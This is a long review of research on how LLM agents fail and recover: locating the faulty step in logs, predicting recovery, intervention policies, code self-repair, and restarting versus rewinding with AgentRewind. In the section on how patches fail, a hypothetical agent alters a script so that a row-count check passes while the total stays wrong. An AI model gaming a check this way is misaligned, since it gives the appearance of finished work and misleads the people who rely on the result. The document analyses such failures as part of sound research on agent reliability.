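Wang and colleagues compared the two definitions on 88 runs from Who&When. Claude marked the earliest fault that led to the failure, without seeing which step people had labelled as decisive. Claude's step matched the labelled one in 40 runs. It was earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. It was later in the other 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and then failed for a different reason.

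### Searching the log

The simplest method gives a model the whole log to read once and asks which step went wrong. *SAFARI* (2026) points out that a long log dilutes the model's attention and may not fit in its context, so it gives the model tools to search the log and read parts of it.

Another method is binary search, in which the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the choice within that half. A 64-step run takes six choices and 126 steps of reading (64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2). But if the model chooses the wrong half once, the later choices can't find the error. A model that chose correctly 90% of the time would get all six right in 53% of runs (0.9^6). In the ledger run, even the first choice is difficult, because steps 1 to 5 look normal and the mismatch with the bank appears in steps 6 to 10.

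A model can also judge the steps one at a time. If it rereads everything so far before each judgement, judging 64 steps means reading up to 2,080 steps in total. *AgentRx* (2026) gives the judgements a firmer basis by deriving constraints and checking the run against them. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* contrasts this with relying on one model to guess. The method depends on having the right constraints. Checking that the spreadsheet has as many rows as the ledger exposes the fault in step 3, but checking that every amount is positive does not.

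Checking every step may reveal several errors, not all of which affected the outcome. *AgentDebug* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore first examines each step for errors in memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system, then chooses the error that led to the failure.

### Testing a cause by rerunning

All these methods use a log to identify a suspected step. To test whether that step caused the fault, a researcher can change it and run the agent again from there.

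*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated this test. A model receives the log, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to the agent's action, and the system reruns everything that follows. If the new run succeeds, the system records that step as the decisive error and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next step, so finding an error at step 40 takes 40 reruns.

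A successful rerun doesn't prove that the corrected step caused the fault. The model that writes the corrections has the answer, so a correction could give part of it away, even though the model is instructed not to reveal the full solution. The agent might also succeed by luck. If 30% of reruns succeeded whatever the correction, the search would stop within the first three steps 66% of the time (1 − 0.7^3), wherever the real error was.

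Repeating each rerun reduces the effect of chance. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent make its choice at a step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It also includes a rule to account for the later steps, which run again too. The paper validates the method on synthetic cases with known causes.

Shen and colleagues measured an agent's chance of success at different points in a run. This took an average of 331 reruns per failed run, about 55 of them to check steps that other models had marked. They could recreate the exact state of only 74% of the runs they tried, because commands in the others printed values that changed each time. Rerunning also requires a safe copy of the environment, which an agent doesn't have if it has already emailed customers, and an automatic test of success, which may not exist for a written report.

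Finding the faulty step takes less work when several attempts at the task already exist, because they can be compared. Li and Cai look for attempts that begin identically, then diverge and end with different results. This narrows the search to the steps after the split, but it works only if the attempts share a beginning and at least one went better.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests a suspected cause outside the failed run. It builds new tasks that keep the suspected condition and checks whether the agent makes the same mistake. For the shop, these tasks could use other ledgers with negative refunds. Repeated failures would support the diagnosis but would not identify which files in the original run need repair.

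### How often models find the step

In the original Who&When study (2025), the best method for naming the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best for naming the decisive step in 14.2%. *AgenTracer* later improved on this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 2,000 failed runs, some labelled by rerunning and others made by planting a fault in a successful run. On Who&When, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18% and DeepSeek-R1 by about 12.21%. Claude matched the human labels in 40 of 88 runs (45%), which also suggests progress, though it was looking for the earliest fault and two thirds of those runs were short.

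Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had cut short 26 of the benchmark's 58 Magentic-One runs, and that the harness had supplied the final answer in 25 of them. In 21 of those 25, the agent labeled as at fault is not the coordinating one, so a method can score well by blaming an agent for an answer that agent didn't write.

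*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disputed labels by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then planting a fault. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. But planted faults may be easier or harder to find than an agent's own, so scores on them may not carry over to ordinary failures.

Rahman and colleagues used naturally occurring errors, which people had located, in coding and terminal tasks.

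| Model | SWE-bench: exact step | SWE-bench: within 3 steps | Terminal-Bench: exact step | Terminal-Bench: within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

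Part of the difference between models comes from how readily they report any mistake. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged far fewer of the failed runs than GPT-5.5. Among the failed runs each model flagged, Opus found the exact step in about 23% and GPT-5.5 in about 27%, a smaller gap than the one in the table.

The faulty step was easier to find in short runs. On scientific data analysis, where runs averaged 10 steps, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63% of the time, though the test had only 38 failed runs. A guess is also more likely to be right when there are fewer steps.

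### Whether the marked step is where the run was lost

A model can match a human label without finding the cause of a failure, because the label may mark a different step. Shen and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in 47 failed SWE-bench runs, using the same instructions as Rahman and colleagues. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the agent's measured chance of success fell the most.

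That comparison is strict, because many runs had no single large drop in the agent's chance of success. In simulations based on the measured runs, even the full rerunning procedure recovered the exact step only 28% of the time. A more direct test compared the chance of success just before and just after 95 of the marked steps and found no fall at 64 of them. The test used a minimum of 16 reruns on each side of a step, which may be too few to detect small falls. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 marked steps tested this way.

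Models tended to mark the step where the agent stated a wrong idea in full or acted on it. Code edits accounted for 31% of the models' marks, compared with 6% of the largest drops. The largest drops usually came while the agent was still exploring.

A step can be a real mistake even if the measured chance of success does not fall there. If an agent omits the refunds at step 3 in 19 of 20 attempts, its chance of success is already low before that step and can't fall much further, yet correcting the step would make the run succeed. Rerunning the same agent shows where it does worse than usual, but for a repair it matters more whether a better action would have helped. Correcting the step would show this, and Shen and colleagues' experiment does not.

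### Whether a diagnosis improves the result

*AgentDebug* reports 17% higher accuracy in finding the step that caused the fault than the strongest earlier method. Its feedback also raised task success by a relative 26% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and WebShop (online shopping). The project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, gives the gain as up to 26%. A relative gain of 26% would raise a 50% success rate to 63%.

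Feedback from the *AgenTracer* model improved two existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes individual steps in failed runs and reruns what follows. This turned a substantial fraction of the failed runs into successes without regenerating each run from the start, on tasks in mathematics, programming, web questions and medical browsing.

These results make targeted feedback look useful, but a gain in task success can also come from an extra attempt or from general advice. To measure how much the diagnosis itself helps, researchers would need to compare otherwise identical attempts given feedback about the right step, feedback about a wrong step, or no feedback.

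Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to find errors, then had it rank several complete runs by how likely each was to be correct and choose the best. They report that success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. The gain came from selecting a run instead of repairing one, so the harness never had to return to the step where a run went wrong.

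### How much diagnosis each response needs

| Response | What the agent or harness must know | In the ledger run |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting | That the result is wrong | The total is $30,000 too high |
| Rewinding | A checkpoint from before the cause | After step 2, or before step 1 if the plan contains the false note |
| Patching | The cause and everything derived from it | The script, the 40 missing rows, the totals, the charts, the summary and any figures typed as text |

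Patching needs the most information because errors spread, so finding the original mistake does not by itself show how much has to be repaired. In Wang and colleagues' records, the faulty state stayed within one part of the system, such as the agents' plans and beliefs, in only 10 of 95 runs. In 43 runs it reached at least three parts, typically passing from a belief into a message to another agent and then into an action.

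An agent can rewind without knowing exactly which step caused the fault, provided it goes back far enough. GPT-5.5 marked a step within three steps of the labelled mistake in 49% of failed SWE-bench runs. Returning to a checkpoint four steps before the marked step would have avoided the mistake in all of those runs, and in any others where the model marked a step too early. Going back further means repeating a few steps, but a checkpoint that is too late leaves the error in place.

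An agent can restart without knowing which step caused the fault, but it still has to decide whether to abandon the current run. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting when a fresh attempt had the better measured chance of success would raise success from 44% to 57% on the affected tasks, assuming the policy never abandons a run that would have succeeded. Restarting whenever a model marked a mistake lowered success by 3 to 8 percentage points. The two GPT-6 models each marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, so restarting at those marks would have discarded good work. The older models often marked mistakes too late or not at all.

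## Repairing the work in place

Patching, an agent's default response to an error, is often the best choice. If the only fault in the shop's report were a wrong chart title, restarting would mean redoing nine steps to correct one line. At an error rate of 2% per step, redoing them would carry a 17% chance of introducing at least one new error. Patches also often succeed, and most of the successful terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied included a recovery from at least one error.

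### How often agents recover without help

Duan and colleagues built a dataset, ReInBench, to measure how often agents resolve their own errors. It contains 1,403 errors across 1,259 runs on desktop applications and websites. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as recovered only if a later step showed that the problem was gone, whether or not the agent had acknowledged it.

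| Agent's model | Kind of task | Runs | Errors | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

Across the three desktop agents, the share was 54.8%. The figure for web tasks was lower, but those runs used a different model and harness, which may explain much of the difference. Their records also lacked screenshots, which made recoveries harder to confirm.

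Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from a larger share of them. It still had the higher recovery rate on tasks where all three desktop models had erred (64.4% against 43.8%). This comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that stronger models make errors that are harder to correct.

Agents usually recovered quickly, with a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. These figures cover only errors that agents resolved. Successful repairs were typically short in terminal tasks too.

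Fixing only some of the errors seems to help little. Among the 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. But a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so its task may also have been harder. Some errors were harmless, since some runs succeeded without any recovery. Even when agents recovered from every marked error, 40% of runs still failed.

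Recovering from one error may help an agent recover from later ones. After a first recovery, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. They may have reused what they had learned, but the same-type figure also favours easy errors, because it includes only types the agent had already recovered from. An agent that has recovered from typing in the wrong field, for example, could find a different type of error much harder.

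Errors also become harder to repair as the agent builds on them. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took real mistakes by agents that operate a computer through its screen, replayed each run to a chosen point after the mistake, and had another agent take over. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 33.5% when it did so five steps after.

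GPT-5.1 recognised about 34% of the errors with or without Jedi-7B, a model that finds the right place on the screen to click. But five steps after the mistake, it completed 11.2% of tasks alone and 29.1% with Jedi-7B, so much of the difficulty lay in carrying out the repair.

### Deciding whether to intervene

If agents resolve many errors within a few steps, a harness that intervenes after every error will interrupt many repairs that would have worked. Duan and colleagues' predictor, ReCoF, estimates whether the agent will recover from a given error. A harness using it would wait if recovery seemed likely and otherwise provide help.

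ReCoF uses the task's goal and up to five steps ending at the error. Several classifiers, trained on earlier errors and their outcomes, turn the text and screenshots into scores for how likely the error is to remain. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, separately gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent will recover. A formula then combines the scores and the verdict, and the weight of each classifier's score depends on the verdict:

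weight = a + b, if the verdict is that the agent will not recover

weight = a − b, if the verdict is that it will

Training sets a and b separately for each classifier, so the formula can, for example, give a classifier more weight when the language model predicts that recovery is unlikely. The formula also accounts for which model the agent runs on. If the resulting probability that the agent will not recover reaches a threshold, ReCoF recommends intervening.

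On 238 test errors from the desktop tasks, ReCoF caught 59% to 75% of those that went unresolved, depending on the agent's model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. It did better than GLM-5.3-Flash's verdict alone when the agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Kimi K2.5. When the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs.

The test supplied the step where each error occurred, so a working harness would first need to detect the error. Duan and colleagues also ran no interventions, so their results show that recovery is partly predictable, but not that acting on the predictions would complete more tasks. Outside help may also fail to fix an error that the agent can't fix alone.

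Acting on accurate predictions of failure can make results worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure from an agent's steps. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it would rate the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several sources, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Neither of the other two models improved.

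An intervention can rescue a failing run or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let p be the agent's failure rate without interventions, r the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures.

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The change is positive when p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld's household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interventions would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, so the predicted gain was about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

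The values of r and d may partly reflect chance, because they come from separate runs, and an agent that rarely succeeds may well fail on a second attempt anyway. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* by continuing the same run twice from the same state, once with an intervention and once without. Their model, Qwen3-14B, always produced its most likely output. They planted errors by giving it outdated observations or withholding them, and the intervention was to look at the environment again.

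They used these pairs to train a policy that estimates the chance of success without the intervention (p₀) and with it (p₁). Its score for intervening is

(1 − p₀) × p₁ − λ × p₀ × (1 − p₁)

The first term is high when the run is likely to fail without help and succeed with it. The second is high when the run is likely to succeed without help and fail with it. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. The policy also requires that an observation error and a failure both seem likely.

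On new tasks, it raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, a net gain of 9 successes in 300 runs, and it never intervened in runs with correct observations. Seven of the nine came from runs where the observation was two actions out of date. The gain is small and applies to errors that a new observation can correct.

### Repair rounds in code

Programming exercises make it easy to measure what each repair adds, because tests show immediately whether a program works. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models 164 problems from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. Each model could attempt up to four repairs per problem. For each repair, it received the problem, its latest program and the error message.

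| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | After 1 repair | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | MBPP, first attempt | After 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
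| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 92.2% |

Repair raised all seven models' scores, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two repairs accounted for at least three quarters of the gain. Some repairs fixed formatting rather than reasoning. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first score was low partly because the program was hard to extract from its longer replies.

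Repair rates also depended on the kind of error. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined name appears in the error message, while a wrong answer gives little indication of its cause.

Asking the model to diagnose an error before fixing it helped. With two repairs, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points when prompted to reason step by step about the cause, and 6.7 when prompted only for a corrected program. Its first-attempt scores also differed by 3 points between these runs, so some of the difference in gains may be chance.

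Fresh attempts also raise the chance of success, so repair is worthwhile only if it raises that chance more than fresh attempts using the same compute. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. They counted every program a model wrote, including repairs, and compared the success rate with that of the same number of independent programs, measured by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

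On 300 problems from APPS, a harder set of programming exercises, GPT-4's results depended on how it divided its attempts between writing new programs and repairing them. When it wrote ten programs and tried to repair each once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of writing 20 independent programs. When it wrote two programs and tried to repair each ten times, its success rate was 0.97 times that of writing 22 independent programs. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that at least one is close enough to correct to repair.

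Poor diagnosis limited how well models repaired their programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it explained the faults itself and 52.6% of the time when people explained them. Explanations from a stronger model also helped weaker models, enough for repair to beat independent attempts at every budget tested.

Arimbur repeated the comparison with four newer models on HumanEval, setting up to five attempts with repair against five independent programs.

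| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with independent programs | Tokens with repair | Tokens with independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair suits capable models, but acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. The repairing models always chose their most likely output, while the independent programs were sampled with more randomness, so the difference could come from the error messages, the randomness or both. Arimbur also notes that the two methods had unequal token budgets.

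Another reason the token counts exaggerate repair's advantage is that repair stopped at the first success, while the independent method produced five programs for every problem, even when the first one worked. By Arimbur's figures, Llama 3.3 70B made 236 attempts with repair and 820 independent attempts. Each attempt used about 475 tokens with repair and 280 without, because a repair prompt includes the failed program. If the independent attempts had also stopped at the first success, they might well have used fewer tokens than repair.

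These are short exercises with an automatic test, and a repair involves a single function. Restarting a long task takes far more work, which favours patching, but patching is also harder if the damage has spread to many files.

### How patches fail

Even after noticing the $30,000 gap, the shop's agent may blame the wrong cause, such as bank fees, and enter an adjustment. The adjustment makes the total match the bank statement, which hides the discrepancy that could have led the agent to the missing refunds.

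An agent that finds the right cause of an error may still leave some of the effects uncorrected. Suppose it corrects the script, regenerates the spreadsheet and replaces "$480,000" with "$450,000" throughout the summary. The summary also gives average revenue of $40,000 a month, which the agent had calculated from the wrong total. That figure should be $37,500, but searching for "480,000" won't find it.

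A patch can also introduce a new fault. If the agent adds the 40 refunds as positive amounts, net revenue rises to $510,000. Llama 4 Maverick also introduced new faults while trying to repair one HumanEval program. The first version gave a wrong answer, the second used an undefined name, the next two gave wrong answers again, and the last timed out.

Sometimes a patch satisfies the check without solving the problem. Suppose the agent checks only that the spreadsheet has 1,200 rows, as the ledger does. It could change the script to replace negative amounts with zero instead of dropping those rows. The check would pass, but the total would still be wrong, at $480,000. Arimbur's study could not detect patches like this because it used the same tests to produce the error messages and to judge whether the program was correct.

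*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair procedure that addresses several of these problems. The model first inspects what the failed attempt left behind and labels each part as trusted, partly trusted, broken or harmful. It then works out from the original request what the result must be, diagnoses the failure, and writes a new test instead of reusing the old ones. If that test fails, the model must discard or redesign its approach instead of patching it further.

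In the ledger case, the agent would keep the column mapping, correct the script, and regenerate the spreadsheet, charts and summary. This is partway between patching and restarting, since the agent keeps its conversation and any correct work but rebuilds everything that came from the faulty script.

### Training agents to recover

Xie and colleagues used this procedure to produce training data. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt terminal tasks and saved the machine's state after each failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, then took over from that state and followed the procedure. The researchers told it that the attempt had failed, but not which tests it had failed. They kept about 10,000 successful recoveries and trained the smaller model on 6,000 of them, without the detailed instructions. In a second stage, they trained that model on new tasks and its own failed attempts, rewarding it for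 passing the tests.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model's success rate rose from 20.2% to 34.8%, compared with 28.0% under ordinary reinforcement learning, which always started from a clean environment. The trained model recovered from more errors of every type, but its recovery rate was still 32% or lower for every type except tool-use errors.

Some of the improvement was probably in general problem-solving, because the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics test that doesn't use a terminal, rose from 73.3% to 93.3%. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence for recovery training than the full gain over the original model is.

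Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, trains agents on tool-use tasks with hints about their own mistakes. A stronger model compares diverging attempts, or examines one that kept repeating the same steps, and writes a hint about what to reconsider. The agent continues from a saved state with that hint in its context. The training step then removes the hint, so the agent learns to act without it.

Qwen3-4B's average score over two benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 36.6, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 39.6 to 45.4. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score to 41.3, a better method of assigning credit to individual actions raised it to 43.2, and the recovery attempts added the last two points or so. The share of errors the agent recovered from barely rose, so much of the overall gain probably came from making fewer errors.

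Bu and colleagues trained two agents, RoTS-7B and RoTS-32B, to operate a computer through its screen. They collected many attempts at 20,000 tasks and joined those that began with the same steps into a tree. They explored points on successful branches where the agent often chose a wrong action. On failed branches, they returned to the likely error and had an agent try again with advice from neighbouring attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models on 800,000 individual steps that passed their checks for correctness, 10% of which showed the agent reflecting on its work.

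RoTS-32B completed 47.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and succeeded in all four attempts at 33.8% of them. OpenCUA-32B, an earlier agent of the same size, completed 34.1% and succeeded in all four attempts at 15.5%. Before this training, the original Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed only 3.9%, so the training must have improved much more than its ability to recover from errors.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the recovery data. With 100,000 training steps in total, Bu and colleagues replaced 10,000 examples of people reflecting on their own mistakes with 10,000 from their tree. Success after a mistake rose from 11.5% to 19.5%, and success on OSWorld rose from 16.1% to 18.8%. Examples based on agents' mistakes were more useful than those based on people's. The researchers all work for Alibaba Cloud, which developed the Qwen-VL models they trained and tested.

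More reflection did not always help. In the same smaller setting, success on OSWorld peaked at 21.4% when reflective steps made up 10% of the data. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflective steps. Even the final agents sometimes used up their step budget by reflecting too much.

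## Continuing, rewinding and restarting compared

An agent that continues after an error and fixes it might still have done better by rewinding to a checkpoint or restarting. To compare these responses, researchers give the same tasks to agents that handle errors in different ways. In two studies that compared all three on long tasks, agents that rewound with notes solved the most tasks. Restarting did better than continuing in some of their tests and worse in others.

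### Fresh starts in short programming tasks

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 models write the HumanEval programs and gave each model up to five chances to debug a program that failed. Debugging usually became less effective with each attempt, and the researchers fitted the decline with an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems the model solves with its first program, E(t) is the effectiveness of debugging attempt t, and λ determines how quickly effectiveness falls. The half-life, ln 2 ÷ λ, is the number of attempts needed to halve effectiveness. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.4624, so the half-life was about 1.5 attempts.

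For this model, with an E₀ of 76.2%, the curve gives an effectiveness of 48% on the first debugging attempt, 30% on the second and 19% on the third. If these are shares of the problems still unsolved at each attempt, the model should finish with 94.3% solved. It finished with 94.2%. The exponential curve fitted 13 of the 18 models very well and three poorly.

Models fix the easy faults first, so later attempts face harder problems, and the decline alone doesn't prove that a long debugging conversation harms the model. The fresh starts are better evidence. Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem when the model's curve predicted that it had lost 50% or 80% of its effectiveness. For Qwen2.5-Coder, that happened after two or four debugging attempts. Each model had six attempts in total, with or without a fresh start.

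The paper's text mentions six models in this test, but its results table lists nine. Seven improved with either restart timing. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart and did better with the later one. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 72.6% to 82.3%, while models that already solved over 90% gained at most about three points. In the paper's examples, the fresh starts didn't use more tokens.

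The continuing model faced the same problems, so differences in difficulty can't explain these gains. But the researchers used the same problems to choose when to restart and to test the restarts, which may have inflated the gains. They also did not compare restarting with writing six independent programs, so the debugging before each restart may have added little. In Arimbur's comparison, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with independent programs than with repair. Most of the models are also old, and a restart here discards only one short function.

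### Restarting with the whole request

Users often give their requirements a few at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied this by splitting 600 instructions into pieces and revealing one piece per message. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers then will say three hours. A later message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the correct answer five hours.

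Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when models received the instructions bit by bit rather than all at once. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were affected about as much as the others. The researchers found that models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then rely on it too heavily.

The splitting itself did little harm. Models that received all the pieces together in a list kept 95.1% of their original performance. On four of the six kinds of task, the researchers also tried restating every piece at the end of the piecemeal conversation.

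| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The pieces one at a time | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| The pieces one at a time, then all of them restated | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| All the pieces together in a new conversation | 90.9% | 84.4% |

In the last two rows, the model had the complete request in its context when it gave its final answer, so the remaining difference of 14 to 18 points is probably due to the old conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result.

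Two of the study's tasks resemble document work. When summarising about twenty documents, GPT-4.1 scored 26.5 if it received the full request at once, 13.3 if the request arrived in pieces, and 26.8 if the pieces arrived together. Neither model tested did worse when translating a document two sentences at a time, a task in which a new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones. A new requirement can change a whole summary, so restarting is most promising when a late requirement affects work already done, as it would if the shop explained only at the end how to treat refunds.

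Piecemeal instructions lower newer models' scores by less, but the loss is still large. In a similar test, Li, Li and colleagues (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) found drops of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the loss also occurs in question answering, and that letting the model retrieve documents doesn't remove it.

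Clearing only the model's own replies improves results little on average. Li and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" but left the user's request split across messages. The average score across all tasks rose from 55.0 to 57.7. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involve calling software functions and fell by 13.3 on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. Much of the benefit of a restart may therefore come from combining the pieces of the request.

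### How AgentRewind works

A restart in these experiments costs one answer, because the model has no files to rebuild. An agent with hours of work on disk has more to lose, and AgentRewind, the recovery system by Zhuang and colleagues, is designed to keep the good part of that work. It operates as follows:

1. At each call to the model, the harness saves the context and a snapshot of the working folder as a checkpoint.
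2. When the agent submits work that fails a check, it receives the feedback and decides whether to repair the present state or go back.
3. To go back, the agent calls a tool that lists up to 80 checkpoints, with a summary of the actions and file changes that followed each one.
4. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note to its restored self, covering, for example, which ideas failed and what to try instead.
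5. The harness restores the files and the context to that checkpoint, adds all the notes written so far, and lets the agent continue.

The harness takes the earlier steps from its log and doesn't run their commands again. The agent can rewind as often as it likes.

### Four strategies on long engineering tasks

To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, it is told only the first requirement it has not met. A task counts as solved when the work meets all its requirements.

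The requirements can conflict if the agent handles them in the wrong order. In one task, the agent must remove leaked passwords from the history of a Git repository and recover colleagues' lost work, which survives only in commits that no branch points to. If the agent cleans out the history first, it destroys the lost work. The researchers ran a reference solution for each task and confirmed that every task can be solved without going back.

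They compared four strategies:

- Continuing is patching, with the feedback added to the conversation.
- Continuing with a safety review adds a second model that blocks any action it judges unsafe.
- Restarting resets the files and the context after every failed submission. The next attempt receives notes on all the earlier check results.
- Rewinding uses AgentRewind.

A run ended when the agent solved the task or failed the same requirement in five submissions in a row. Runs had no limit on time, steps or tokens. The researchers also tested three of the strategies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer version of the terminal benchmark, with 89 tasks.

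| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Continuing with a safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% | not tested |
| Restarting with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Rewinding with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Rewinding came first in all three columns. The MettleBench figures are averages of three runs. On that benchmark, rewinding's lead over restarting was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.031) but not for GPT-5.4 mini (p = 0.102). Its lead over the next best strategy was small on tasks that continuing agents finished or abandoned quickly, and larger on tasks where they ran longer. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, rewinding solved 74 tasks and continuing solved 70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

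Restarting solved far more MettleBench tasks than continuing did, but seven fewer Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini, restarting solved more MettleBench tasks than continuing but made no more progress on average. It met 64.5% of the requirements, counted in order up to the first unmet one, while continuing met 64.6%.

### What the rewind has to restore

Zhuang and colleagues removed one part of AgentRewind at a time and tested GPT-5.4 on MettleBench again.

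| What happens when the agent goes back | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Files and context restored, notes added | 87.8% |
| Files restored, context kept, notes added | 65.9% |
| Files and context restored, no notes | 51.2% |
| Context restored, files kept, notes added | 43.9% |
| The agent never goes back (continuing) | 62.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without restoring its files was worse than not rewinding at all. The conversation then describes the folder as it was before the mistake, but the folder still contains all the changes the agent has made since.

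Going back without notes also did worse than continuing. The model in these runs always chose its most likely output, so it was likely to repeat its mistake, as in Gumaan's experiments.

Restoring the files but keeping the conversation worked about as well as continuing, perhaps because the conversation still contained the false conclusions from the abandoned attempt.

A separate experiment tested whether rewinding helps an agent that is already stuck. The researchers took 50 continuing runs that had ended after five failures on the same requirement. They made two identical copies of each run's files and context, then let one agent continue and another rewind. They told both agents that the previous approach had failed repeatedly and to look for a different one. The continuing agents solved 4 of the 50 tasks (8%), and the rewinding agents solved 15 (30%).

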